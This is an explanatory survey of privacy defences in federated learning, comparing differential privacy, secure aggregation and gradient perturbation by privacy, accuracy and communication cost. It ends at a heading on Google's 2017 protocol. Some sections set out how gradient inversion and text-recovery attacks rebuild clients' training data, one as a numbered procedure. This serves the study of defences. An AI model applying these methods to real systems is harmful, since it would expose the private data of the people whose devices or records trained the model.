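# Privacy, accuracy and communication cost in defences for distributed learning

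## What clients send, what it reveals and how the three costs are measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or institutions that hold it. A central server coordinates the work. The participants, or clients, may be millions of phones (the cross-device setting) or a handful of hospitals or banks (the cross-silo setting). Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the server only the resulting change to the model. Researchers at Google introduced the method around 2016, and Google, Apple and Meta have since used it in production, for example to improve word suggestions on phone keyboards.

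The model updates that clients send can still reveal the data they were computed from. Three families of defence try to prevent this. Differential privacy adds a measured amount of random noise, cryptographic aggregation hides individual updates and shows only their total, and ad hoc perturbation alters the updates in the hope of making them useless to an attacker. All three have drawbacks, and *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between model performance, privacy and efficiency. Defences are hard to compare mostly because researchers measure each of these in several incompatible ways.

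### One round of federated averaging

Most systems descend from federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed. Training proceeds in rounds, and one round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random group of clients, the cohort, and sends each of them the current model w, which is a list of d numbers (the weights).
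2. Each client k splits its data into small batches. For each batch b it computes the gradient ∇ℓ(w; b), the direction in which the prediction error rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way: w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where η sets the size of the step. It goes through its data one or more times.
3. The client sends back its new weights wₖ or, what amounts to the same thing, the difference between wₖ and the model it received. This difference is the update, a vector with d coordinates.
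4. The server averages the results, giving a client with more examples more weight: w ← Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ, where nₖ is the number of examples on client k and n the total. Then the next round begins.

In the simplest version, each client takes a single gradient step per round. Taking many steps requires more computation on the phone but can greatly reduce the number of rounds. McMahan, Moore and colleagues trained a next-word model with 4,950,544 weights on posts by more than 500,000 authors, with 200 clients per round. The model took 820 rounds to reach 10.5% accuracy with one step per round, but only 35 with federated averaging, which takes many. At four bytes per weight, that cuts the total upload from about 3.2 terabytes to about 140 gigabytes. The gain depends on how similar the clients' data are. In handwritten digit recognition, the number of rounds to 99% accuracy fell from 626 to 18 when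 every client held a random mix of digits, but only from 483 to 173 when most clients held just two of the ten digits.

### Why an update carries information about the data

An update cannot contain more information than the data it came from, and it usually contains much less, but what remains may still include the sensitive part. McMahan, Moore and colleagues give an example in a footnote. If a text model has a separate weight for every word in the vocabulary, a word that the user never typed does not affect the error, so its gradient is zero. The non-zero entries of the update therefore show which words the user typed.

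Larger networks mix their inputs more thoroughly, which makes the inputs harder to recover from an update, but information still leaks. *SoK* (2025), a review of data minimisation in machine learning, cites attacks in which a curious server extracts whole training examples from one user's update. Shao and colleagues classify the attacks by what the attacker wants to learn. Reconstruction attacks try to recover the data itself. The main example is gradient inversion, which searches for inputs whose gradient matches the observed one. Membership inference tries to determine only whether a given record was used in training. Property inference tries to identify a general trait of a client's dataset.

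A mix of many people's gradients is harder to attack than one person's, though attacks are still possible. Much of the cryptographic work starts from this observation.

### Who may be attacking

A defence is reliable only if it makes the right assumption about who can see the data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes attackers by which part of the system they can access.

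The server is the obvious threat to privacy because it receives every update. A semi-honest server (many papers write "honest-but-curious") follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) explains that this models an intruder or employee who can store and analyse everything the server receives but cannot deploy new code on it. A malicious server can also depart from the protocol, for instance by sending clients a model altered to make their updates more revealing. Protection against a semi-honest server is much easier to achieve, and a good deal of the literature covers only that case.

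Other clients see less, but they receive the model in every round they join and can tamper with it. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists an active form of membership inference that uses gradient ascent. The attacker raises the model's error on a chosen record, then checks whether it falls. If another client holds that record, its training lowers the error again.

Anyone who receives the finished model is also a potential attacker. Engineers may see several versions from different training runs. In the cross-device setting, the final model may go to hundreds of millions of phones, and the owner of a compromised phone can inspect every weight. Hiding the updates from the server does not protect against them. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* also describes a property inference attack that needs only the shared model and works even with cryptographic aggregation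 in place.

Attackers can also collude. As is typical of the cryptographic papers, *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2021) gives both a semi-honest and a malicious version of its protocol, and allows the server to collude with some corrupted clients as long as a majority of clients remain honest. That assumption is stronger than it looks on phones, where anyone able to register many fake devices could supply the corrupted clients.

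### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anybody can learn from an output, whatever else they know and however clever their attack. Take two datasets D and D′ that are adjacent, meaning that one person's data is in one of them and missing from the other. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

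A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 2.72, plus an allowance δ. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000. People usually choose a δ well below one divided by the number of participants. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

To get such a guarantee for a sum of updates, one first has to limit how far a single client can move the sum. Clipping does this. An update u longer than a chosen cap S shrinks to length S and keeps its direction:

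clip(u) = u · min(1, S/‖u‖).

The cap S is hard to choose because a low value distorts many updates, while a high value requires more noise. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) tune it by experiment in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*.

The next ingredient is Gaussian noise: an independent random number with standard deviation σ, added to each coordinate of the sum. The ratio σ/S is the noise multiplier. The textbook formula for a sufficient amount of noise is σ = S·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, with a proof for ε below 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, replaced it with an exact condition. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the noise suffices if and only if

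Φ(S/2σ − εσ/S) − e^ε · Φ(−S/2σ − εσ/S) ≤ δ.

This condition does not depend on the number of coordinates d, so each coordinate needs the same noise whether the model has a thousand weights or a billion. Large models are hard to train privately because the noise is added to every coordinate, so its total squared size, dσ², grows with the model, while the length of a clipped update never exceeds S.

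Training takes many rounds, and each one weakens the privacy guarantee. Adding up the ε of the rounds gives a valid bound on the total privacy loss, but a looser one than necessary. Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) is a related definition with a single parameter ρ, which equals S²/2σ² for Gaussian noise. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* that the ρ of successive rounds add up exactly, and that one can convert the total to an (ε, δ) pair at the end.

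Who adds the noise makes a great difference:

- In **central** differential privacy, clients send their clipped updates as they are, and the server adds the noise to the total. This gives the best accuracy for a given ε, and it requires trusting the server.
- In **local** differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to make its own message private. Nobody needs to trust the server, but the noise of all the clients piles up in the total.
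- In **distributed** differential privacy, each client adds a small share of the noise, too little to protect it alone. A secure computation then releases only the sum, in which the shares together reach the central amount.

A variant of the distributed approach uses a shuffler, an intermediary that removes senders' identities from their messages and mixes the messages before the server sees them.

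### Cryptography and perturbation

Secure aggregation is a protocol that shows the server the sum of the clients' vectors but no individual vector, commonly by adding random masks that cancel in the sum. It does not limit what the sum itself reveals. For this reason, Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) combine it with differential privacy in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*. *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method that uses secure aggregation alone, describes the two techniques as complementary.

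Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up encrypted updates without decrypting them. Whoever holds the decryption key could also read individual clients' updates, so either an outside party that does not collude with the server must keep the key, or the clients must split it among themselves.

Perturbation defences change the update without a proof of differential privacy. A client may set the small coordinates of its gradient to zero (pruning), add a little noise, or mask part of the vector. These methods add little overhead and are easy to add to an existing system, but the evidence for them comes from experiments.

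A server can also run the aggregation inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of the machine that can prove to outsiders which program it runs. This changes whom the clients must trust, and designers can combine it with any of the methods above.

### Measuring privacy

Some papers prove a privacy budget, stated as (ε, δ) or ρ. Others run an attack against the defended system and report how often the attack succeeds.

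A privacy budget ε does limit how well attacks can work. Under pure ε-differential privacy, a membership test that wrongly flags a fraction α of the people who were not in the data can correctly flag at most a fraction min(e^ε·α, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − α)) of those who were. With ε = 1 and α = 1%, the limit is 2.7%, hardly better than the 1% expected from random guessing. With ε = 19.61 and the same α, it is practically 100%.

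The US Census Bureau published that last number for the 2020 redistricting data, after converting a zCDP guarantee to ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and critics took it as a sign that the protection was nearly worthless. Terada and colleagues found that, at a 1% false positive rate, the original zCDP guarantee restricts attackers as much as a pure ε of 4.25 would. This caps an attacker's true positive rate at about 70%, which is weak protection but still some. Their work builds on a point in the official US guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), that a single (ε, δ) pair can be a much looser statement than the guarantee behind it.

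Inferring a privacy budget from attack results is even less reliable. A successful attack puts a lower bound on ε, but a failed one doesn't show that ε is small, because a better attack may exist. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-examined five defences that had done well in published tests on image classifiers. They adapted the attack to each defence, aimed it at the most vulnerable records, and found that the earlier tests had understated the leakage by an order of magnitude.

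They also built a deliberately absurd "defence" that reveals only whether one particular record was in the training set. Across a dataset of 50,000 records, the usual success rate of an attack on it exceeds the false positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence passes the test even though it gives one person no privacy.

The two kinds of figure cannot be converted into each other. An ε of 8 does not predict how often a realistic attack will work, and a reconstruction attack that recovers no images does not imply any value of ε. One way to compare a proved method with a perturbation defence is to run the same strong attack on both. When Aerni and colleagues did this, all five defences performed worse than ordinary differentially private training, even with its noise set so low that its formal guarantee was meaningless.

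A privacy budget also needs a unit, which specifies whose or what data it protects. Many papers protect a single record, such as one photo or one typed sentence. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues point out that this is too little for a keyboard, because one user contributes thousands of examples and may type the same secret several times. They therefore defined adjacent datasets as differing in everything one user contributed. This user-level guarantee comes fairly naturally in federated learning, since clipping a client's whole update limits the effect of all the examples behind it at once. An ε for records and an ε for users are different quantities, even when the numbers match. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of how to label differential privacy claims, listed the unit among the things any claim should state. The ε also depends on whether "adjacent" means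 removing a client or replacing it with another. Kairouz and colleagues note that replacement would double the ε in their theorem.

### Measuring accuracy and communication

Utility usually means test accuracy, the share of correct predictions on data kept out of training. Companies with a deployed product may prefer a product metric, such as how often people accept a suggested word. Theoretical papers tend to use squared error, the squared distance between the average the server computes and the true average of the updates. This measure is simple and comparable across methods, but it covers only one round, and no fixed formula converts it to test accuracy.

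Communication has at least three components. The first is the number of bits each client sends per round, which is d times the bits per coordinate. Quantisation lowers the bits per coordinate, and sparsification lowers the number of coordinates sent. The second is the number of rounds, because halving the message size saves nothing if it doubles the rounds. The third is lost messages. Phones take part only when idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and they often drop out halfway. Daly and colleagues mention two remedies in use: inviting more clients than necessary and letting clients report at different times. In plain averaging, a lost update only makes the sample smaller, but it can spoil a sum that relies on masks cancelling out.

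Good results on one measure often hide worse results on another. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues trained a language model on data from 763,430 users. Without privacy protection, it reached 17.5% accuracy in 4,120 rounds of 100 users each. With a user-level privacy guarantee of ε = 4.6 at δ = 10⁻⁹, it reached the same accuracy in 4,980 rounds averaging 5,000 users each. This raised the number of updates roughly sixtyfold, from about 412,000 to nearly 25 million. The extra updates require more computation in a data centre, and on phones they would also require more uploads.

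### The running example

To make the methods easier to compare, this section uses the same example throughout, a single round with 10,000 clients, updates of one million coordinates clipped to length 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which is a reasonable choice for 10,000 people. Privacy is defined for whole clients, so two rounds are adjacent if they differ only in that one client's update is replaced with zero. Updates of this size are realistic for phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues worked with models of 0.2 to 5 million weights, and in 2024 Daly and colleagues wrote that practical systems could still reliably train only models with millions of parameters.

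Without compression, each client sends 32 bits per coordinate, for a total of 32 million bits, or 4 megabytes. The server receives 40 gigabytes. At an upload speed of 1 megabyte per second, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues treated as a typical upper limit, a phone takes four seconds to send its 4 megabytes.

The textbook formula gives noise with standard deviation σ = 4.84, although its proof strictly requires ε < 1 and here ε = 1. Balle and Wang's exact condition gives σ = 3.73, which reduces the variance by about 40%. The three variants of differential privacy compare as follows.

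| Variant | Noise per coordinate | Squared error of the average | Who could see a client's bare update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 3.73, added once | 0.14 | The server |
| Distributed | 0.037 from each client, 3.73 in total | 0.14 | Nobody, if the secure sum holds |
| Local | 3.73 from each client | 1,390 | Nobody |

The true average has length at most 1, so a server that ignored its clients and always answered zero would have a squared error of at most 1. The local method, with plain Gaussian noise, has an error over a thousand times larger than that and would need 100 million clients to match the 0.14 of the other two. These figures understate the local method's error, because local privacy normally has to hold between any two updates a client might send. Those can be a distance of 2 apart, which doubles the noise and quadruples the error. An error of 0.14 is not small either. It corresponds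 to a noise vector of length 0.37, which may well be longer than the true average, since real updates partly cancel when averaged. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction each round and the true average does not.

The round satisfies zCDP with ρ = 0.036. If the same clients took part in 100 such rounds, adding the ε values would give a total of 100, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Adding the ρ values gives 3.6, which converts to an ε below 16.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This is much better but still weak.

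Dropouts have different effects under central and distributed noise. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 phones drop out before reporting. With central noise, the server still adds the full amount, so privacy is unchanged, but the squared error rises from 0.14 to 0.17. With distributed noise, a tenth of the noise is lost with the phones. The error rises only to 0.15, but ρ rises from 0.036 to 0.040, so the remaining clients get less privacy than the designers promised them.

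## Pruned and noised gradients tested against reconstruction attacks

In the simplest defences, a client prunes or quantises its update, or adds a little noise to it, just before sending it. Soteria, a more elaborate defence of this kind, masks the features an attacker would use to rebuild an image. Pruning and quantisation also save bandwidth. Early experiments suggested that they kept attackers from reconstructing the training data, but better attacks have since overturned most of those results.

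### How gradient inversion works

In the simplest case, the attacker can calculate the input directly from the gradients instead of searching for it. Suppose a neuron computes z = w·x + b from an input x. By the chain rule, the gradient of the error ℓ with respect to the weights w is (∂ℓ/∂z)·x, and the gradient with respect to b is ∂ℓ/∂z. Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. If several examples activate the neuron, the quotient is only a weighted mixture of them. *ARES* (2026), a paper on such attacks, explains that malicious servers often get around this by altering the model so that a single example activates a given neuron.

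A semi-honest server has to take the model as it is, and for a deep network it searches instead. It knows the weights w and the client's gradient g. It starts from a random image x′ with a guessed label y′, computes the gradient that this image would have produced, and adjusts the image to bring the two gradients closer. After thousands of such steps it has an approximate solution to

minimise over x′, y′: Dist(∇ℓ(w; x′, y′), g) + α·R(x′).

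*TIP* (2026), a perturbation defence, gives the two usual choices for the distance as the squared difference between the gradients and one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine distance ignores the gradients' lengths. The term R penalises images that look unnatural, for instance by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation), and α sets its weight.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, trace how quickly gradient inversion attacks improved. In 2019, Zhu, Liu and Han recovered batches of up to eight small images from simple networks. A year later, Geiping and colleagues switched to the cosine distance, added total variation, and recovered up to 100 small images or one high-resolution photograph.

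Large batches and local training both make the search harder. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 unknown values, so a batch of 32 has 98,304, while the number of gradient entries stays the same. A client that takes several local steps sends the sum of gradients computed at weights the server never saw, so the attacker has to simulate the whole local run. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) notes that most early attacks started from the gradient of a single example or batch, which avoids this problem.

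The attacker also needs the labels. For a single image, the attacker can read the label from the gradient of the output biases, because with the usual loss function only the correct class has a negative entry. If several images in a batch share a label, the attacker can't easily tell how many share it. Finally, many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs of each layer by the mean and variance of the current batch. Without those statistics, the attacker would compute the wrong gradient even from the correct images.

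### Pruning and mixing against the best attack of 2021

Huang and colleagues noticed that the code for Geiping's attack received the labels and batch statistics along with the gradient, although clients need to share only the gradient. They removed each of the two extra inputs in turn. Without the batch statistics, an attacker could still use the averages that clients publish at the end of training. Substituting these averages directly gave poor images. Using them as a guide while estimating the true statistics worked much better on a batch of 16 small images, though some detail was missing. The same method produced nothing recognisable from a single high-resolution photograph. Withholding the labels also lowered the quality of the reconstructions.

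When testing defences, they gave the attacker both items back to get closer to the worst case. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked 50 of the images. Besides pruning, they tried two methods that change the images before training. MixUp blends each image with a few others, and InstaHide also flips the sign of randomly chosen pixel values. They used the weaker version of InstaHide, which blends only private images. They scored each reconstruction by LPIPS, which measures perceived difference from the original, so higher values mean less leakage. The results below are for batches of 32.

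| Defence | Test accuracy | Average LPIPS | LPIPS of the attacker's best image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Pruning 70% of entries | 93.0% | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Pruning 90% | 90.6% | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Pruning 99% | 88.6% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Pruning 99.9% | 83.6% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| MixUp, four images | 92.3% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| InstaHide, four images | 90.0% | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MixUp and 90% pruning | 91.4% | 0.62 | 0.37 |
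| InstaHide and 90% pruning | 86.1% | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Zhu and colleagues found that pruning 70% of gradient entries defeated their own attack. Huang and colleagues tested a newer attack and could still recognise the reconstructed images after pruning 90% of the entries. They concluded that pruning 99.9% might be safe, but this lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points.

The threshold is probably so high because a gradient contains far more numbers than the images an attacker is trying to reconstruct. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so pruning 90% of the gradient leaves 1.1 million numbers, compared with 98,304 unknown pixel values in a batch of 32. Pruning 99.9% leaves about 11,000 numbers, fewer than the unknowns. This rough count overstates the protection from pruning, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and an image therefore has fewer real unknowns than pixels.

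Combining InstaHide with 90% pruning gave the best protection. It made reconstructions from batches of 32 almost unrecognisable, but lowered accuracy by seven points. With batches of 16, the attacker's images were closer to the originals with MixUp (an average LPIPS of 0.34) than without any defence (0.45). This is probably because the attacker in this test could observe 20 passes through the data, in which each private image appeared in many different blends, and knew how the client had blended them.

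InstaHide also makes the attack slower. Huang and colleagues estimated that recovering one image takes 15 minutes on one graphics processor with no defence or with pruning alone. With InstaHide, it takes 934 hours if the client holds 5,000 images and more than four million hours if it holds 500,000. These estimates assume the best decoding algorithm known at the time, so a faster one would lower them.

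They concluded that the leading attacks "can currently be defended against with minor data utility loss". They advised clients to keep batch statistics private, avoid batches smaller than 32 and combine defences.

### Rebuilding images from compressed updates

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) soon overturned that verdict in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, using a stronger attack on a more realistic client. The client trained on batches of 16 photographs for five local epochs (passes through its data) before sending anything. The photographs were 128 × 128 pixels and came from ImageNet, a large public collection. The attacker was a semi-honest server, assumed to have already worked out the labels.

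The attack searches for a small version of each image, a quarter as wide and a quarter as high, which reduces the unknowns from 49,152 to 3,072 per image. In every iteration the attacker enlarges the small image, feeds it to the model and compares the resulting update with the client's. A separate neural network, trained on other ImageNet pictures, then sharpens the blurry result. Together the two changes lowered the LPIPS from about 0.7 to 0.2 and the iterations from around 10,000 to 100. The small image stayed blurry without sharpening, and sharpening without the small image gave nothing recognisable.

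With this attack, Yue and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from updates rounded to three bits per entry and from updates with 95% of the entries removed. They also recovered the main objects and the background from updates that contained only the sign of each entry. An attacker can see how the client compresses its updates and apply the same compression to the candidate gradients. Signs change abruptly and so give the search no direction to follow, so Yue and colleagues applied a smooth approximation of the sign function to the candidate gradients and compared the result with the client's signs.

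Soteria also failed. It estimates which features entering one fully connected layer reveal most about the input and removes them, which in effect masks part of that layer's gradient. Yue and colleagues used the strongest setting from the Soteria paper, a pruning rate of 80%, and still reconstructed images close to the originals. They also cite an earlier objection by Balunović that an attacker can work around the one protected layer.

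Adding noise worked better than pruning. At the strongest setting, a signal-to-noise ratio of −20 decibels, the noise had a hundred times the power of the gradient. The trained model's accuracy fell severely, but some structure was still visible in the reconstructions. Structure can survive this much noise because the noise spreads over all the entries of the gradient, while the search has only a few thousand unknowns to fit, and most of the noise points in directions that no image could produce.

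Part of what these reconstructions show comes from the sharpening network, which has learned what ImageNet photographs look like and may add plausible detail that the gradient does not contain. Yue and colleagues also remark that the images get gradually worse as the noise increases, so it is hard to say where an attack stops succeeding. Their main point still holds, because Soteria had passed its published tests against the older attacks and, with no change to the defence, failed against this one.

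A defence has to withstand every attack, but an experiment tries only a few. The five defences that Aerni and colleagues re-examined failed in the same way against attacks adapted to them. In *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks*, Chen, Gürsoy and Lei (2024) tried to address this problem by deriving lower bounds on any attacker's reconstruction error, one for added noise and one for pruning. They then tuned both defences to the model and its parameters. Such a bound is stronger evidence than a failed attack, but it is a weaker guarantee than differential privacy, since an attacker may learn something sensitive, such as whether a person is in the data, without reconstructing anything.

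### Protecting only what the user chooses

A defence can also reduce the loss of accuracy by protecting only some attributes. *RecUP-FL* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lets each user choose which attributes to hide, such as age or race, and leaves the rest of the update largely intact.

The client stores 20 small neural networks, each trained to predict the chosen attribute from an update. It then looks for a small change to its update that makes their predictions wrong, the same way researchers construct adversarial examples against image classifiers. To make the change work on attackers' models it has never seen, the client repeats the process ten times with five randomly chosen networks. It uses four to compute the change and the fifth as a stand-in for the unknown attacker's model.

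In a test on recordings of spoken digits, the attacker tried to sort speakers into four groups by sex and native-speaker status. In the first round, RecUP-FL lowered the attacker's success rate to below 30% with little loss of utility, while the other defences left it around 70%. On photographs of faces, at equal utility, RecUP-FL lowered the success rate for race by 33 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the others. It also made reconstructed faces worse. Its advantage shrinks as users protect more attributes. With five, attackers still guessed race correctly 65% of the time, compared with about 75% under Soteria.

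Cui and colleagues state that the method gives no differential privacy guarantee. Their "perturbation budget" ε limits the size of the change and is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. The attackers' classifiers learned from the same data as the client's 20 networks, but an attacker who knows about the defence could also run it and train a classifier on altered updates, which is a harder test. The networks take up about 900 megabytes, a lot for a phone, but the method needs little computation. It takes 0.07 seconds per round on a data-centre processor, compared with 5.2 seconds for Soteria and 0.02 for pruning.

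### The defences of 2026

The most recent comparison is Ren and Zhang's *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (November 2026). They treat every perturbation defence as a function that alters the true gradient, and judge it by whether training still reaches the same final error as it would without the defence, and by how far any data that would produce the altered gradient must lie from the real data. For strongly convex error functions, they prove that training with pruning reaches the same final error but training with noise of a fixed size does not, because the gradient shrinks near the end of training and becomes small relative to the noise.

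Their own method, NODE, therefore scales the noise to the gradient. It adds noise only at right angles to the gradient, so the altered version always has the same cosine similarity α with the true one. They tested it against five attacks. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for the original 2019 attack and for CI-Net, a 2023 attack that uses a generative network. The scores are SSIM, a measure of image similarity. A score of 1 means the images are identical, so lower scores mean a better defence.

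| Defence | Test accuracy | SSIM, 2019 attack | SSIM, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Pruning 90% | 89.7% | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Noise, σ = 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Soteria | 89.2% | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| NODE, α = 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| NODE, α = 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Pruning appears to protect well against the 2019 attack (third column) but hardly at all against CI-Net (fourth column). On chest X-rays, Soteria limited the 2019 attack to a score of 0.02, but CI-Net still reached 0.96 against Soteria, compared with 0.95 when there was no defence.

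NODE does well in both columns, but so did Soteria and pruning in their first tests, and all five attacks are older than NODE. The theory does not establish that NODE is safe either, because the safety condition measures how far an attacker goes wrong by trying to match the altered gradient exactly. A defence that merely doubled the gradient would meet this condition, yet an attacker could undo it by dividing by two.

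Ren and Zhang also state that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as ordinary noisy training, provided that no single example has a gradient much longer than the average one. This can't be right under the standard definition, because NODE makes the altered gradient exactly 1/α times as long as the true one. If adding one record changes the length of a client's gradient at all, the outputs with and without that record always have different lengths, so no finite ε works with any δ below 1. The fixed angle between the true and altered gradients is also a weakness, because a server that suspects a client of holding a particular batch can compute that batch's gradient and check whether its cosine similarity with the message is exactly α.

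### Recovering sentences from a sum

Text was long a harder target than images, because an attacker cannot adjust a word gradually and a nearly correct word may be useless. In *MineGrad* (2026), however, a server that saw a client's gradient could reconstruct the text almost perfectly. The clients fine-tuned language models with LoRA, which trains two thin matrices alongside each large one and sends only those. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 4, LoRA reduces the upload from 589,824 numbers to 6,144. Longer sequences and lower ranks made the reconstructions worse, but the attack still worked at rank 4.

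In *MineGrad*, the attacker is the server and sees one client's gradient at a time. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, put a semi-honest client in the attacker's place. Such a client sees only the shared model, so it has to work from the combined contributions of all the others. In the setting they describe, with c clients that each send one gradient, the attack goes like this:

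1. The attacker subtracts the new model from the previous one and divides by the learning rate, which gives the average gradient G. It removes its own gradient G₀ to get the average of the others, R = (cG − G₀)/(c − 1).
2. It lists the tokens (words or parts of words) that occur in the others' data. In many models only these have non-zero rows in the gradient of the input word table, the same leak that McMahan and colleagues described in their footnote.
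3. It assembles candidate sentences token by token and keeps the most promising beginnings at each step. The score combines how well the next token fits the gradient with how likely the language model considers it.
4. It computes the gradient of each finished candidate and checks whether the contributions of several of its tokens appear in R, all at the same scale.
5. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences from R and returns to step 2. With those sentences gone, fainter ones become detectable.

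Earlier attacks on text broke down when the number of tokens in the gradient exceeded the model's hidden dimension, the length of the vector that represents each token inside the network. The main experiment went well past that limit, with four clients contributing 32 film-review sentences each, up to 2,048 tokens in total, to a model with a hidden dimension of 768. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences word for word. Seven further passes that yielded new sentences raised the total to 100, with no false sentences. The highest recovery rate in this range was 80.2%. Three earlier attacks recovered no complete sentence in any setting. This exact-match test slightly understates the performance of the best of them, DAGER, which cannot recover the last token of a sentence in this kind of training and so fails even if it gets every other token right.

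The attack took only 11 to 19 minutes on one graphics processor for 64 sentences of up to 16 tokens. Secure aggregation would not stop it, because the attacker does not use individual updates.

The attack works best on a family of models that process attention and word-level computations in parallel. On GPT-2, which has a different design, a reduced version of the attack produced 57 sentences across all tests, of which 38 were correct. The attack is also less accurate on long texts. When sentences could be up to 96 tokens long, a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong.

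Shrikanth and colleagues tried several simple defences in the main experiment. Clipping the gradients had no effect, and neither did varying the number of local steps and the learning rate across 20 configurations. Adding Gaussian noise, at every level they tried, reduced the number of recovered sentences to zero. FedAdam, which updates the shared model in a way that flattens the differences between large and small gradient entries, did the same. They warn that an attacker who allowed for FedAdam might still succeed. The same caution applies to the noise, because the attack relies on close numerical agreement in step 4 and they did not adapt it to noisy gradients.

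### Whether realistic settings are enough

Some researchers think the danger of reconstruction attacks is overstated. In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested leading attacks under a range of conditions and concluded that they pose a limited threat to practical systems, largely because of how real clients train. *Hear No Evil* (2025) similarly argues that large batches hinder semi-honest servers and that clients can detect malicious servers by running statistical checks on the model before training it.

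The newest experiments support this only in part. Ren and Zhang's experiments do not test it, because they chose conditions that favour the attacker: three clients, a single local step, batches of 16 and a type of network known to leak more than most. Yue and colleagues had already shown that five local epochs do not protect a batch of 16. *ARES* describes an attack by a malicious server that works on realistically large batches and leaves the model's architecture unchanged, which removes one of the more obvious signs of tampering. It is not known whether the checks in *Hear No Evil* would detect this attack.

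Summing over more tokens does make the attack on text less effective. In separate tests on very short sentences, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered a little over 40% when the sum contained 512 tokens, and the rate approached zero in their largest settings. If each of the 10,000 clients in the running example contributed one sentence of eight tokens, the sum would contain 80,000 tokens, more than in any of their tests, and another client using the present method would probably recover nothing from it. But four hospitals fine-tuning a language model together on small batches would be in roughly the same situation as the main experiment.

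A large cohort protects clients from each other, but not from a server that receives every update separately, because that server can attack each client's batch individually.

### Bits, accuracy and privacy in the running example

The compression methods save a great deal of bandwidth. In the running example, an uncompressed update takes 32 million bits. A pruned update must include the position of each remaining entry as well as its value, which adds 20 bits per entry when there are a million possible positions.

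| Alteration | Bits per client |
|---|---|
| None, added noise, NODE or RecUP-FL | 32 million |
| Pruning 90% | 5.2 million |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 3 million |
| Pruning 95% | 2.6 million |
| Signs only | 1 million |
| Pruning 99.9% | 52,000 |

Soteria saves very little communication because it masks only one layer. Accuracy falls by one to four percentage points in most of the tests above, and the loss reaches ten points only with the most extreme pruning.

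None of these methods comes with a useful privacy guarantee, and in the running example the noisy ones fall far short of one. Suppose each client adds Gaussian noise about ten times as long as its update, roughly the amount in NODE at α = 0.1 and in the strongest setting of Yue and colleagues. Spread over a million coordinates, this noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01 per coordinate. Averaging over 10,000 clients reduces the squared error to 0.01, well below the 0.14 of central differential privacy. But for a server that sees the individual message, noise of 0.01 per coordinate on an update of length 1 corresponds to ρ = 5,000. The guarantee at ε = 1 needs ρ = 0.036 and noise of 3.73 per coordinate, more than 370 times as much.

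## Google's secure aggregation protocol of 2017

A server that runs federated averaging needs only the sum of the clients' updates. If it received nothing else, it could no longer attack clients one by one, and the model would lose no accuracy. Researchers at Google designed a protocol for phones that gives the server only this sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) develops the protocol in stages. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the full version with proofs and measurements.

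Phones make this difficult because they cannot contact each other directly, have no built-in way to check each other's identity, and may go offline at any moment. Data is also expensive on some phone plans, so the designers wanted the protocol to send at most twice as many bits as an unprotected upload.

### Masks that cancel

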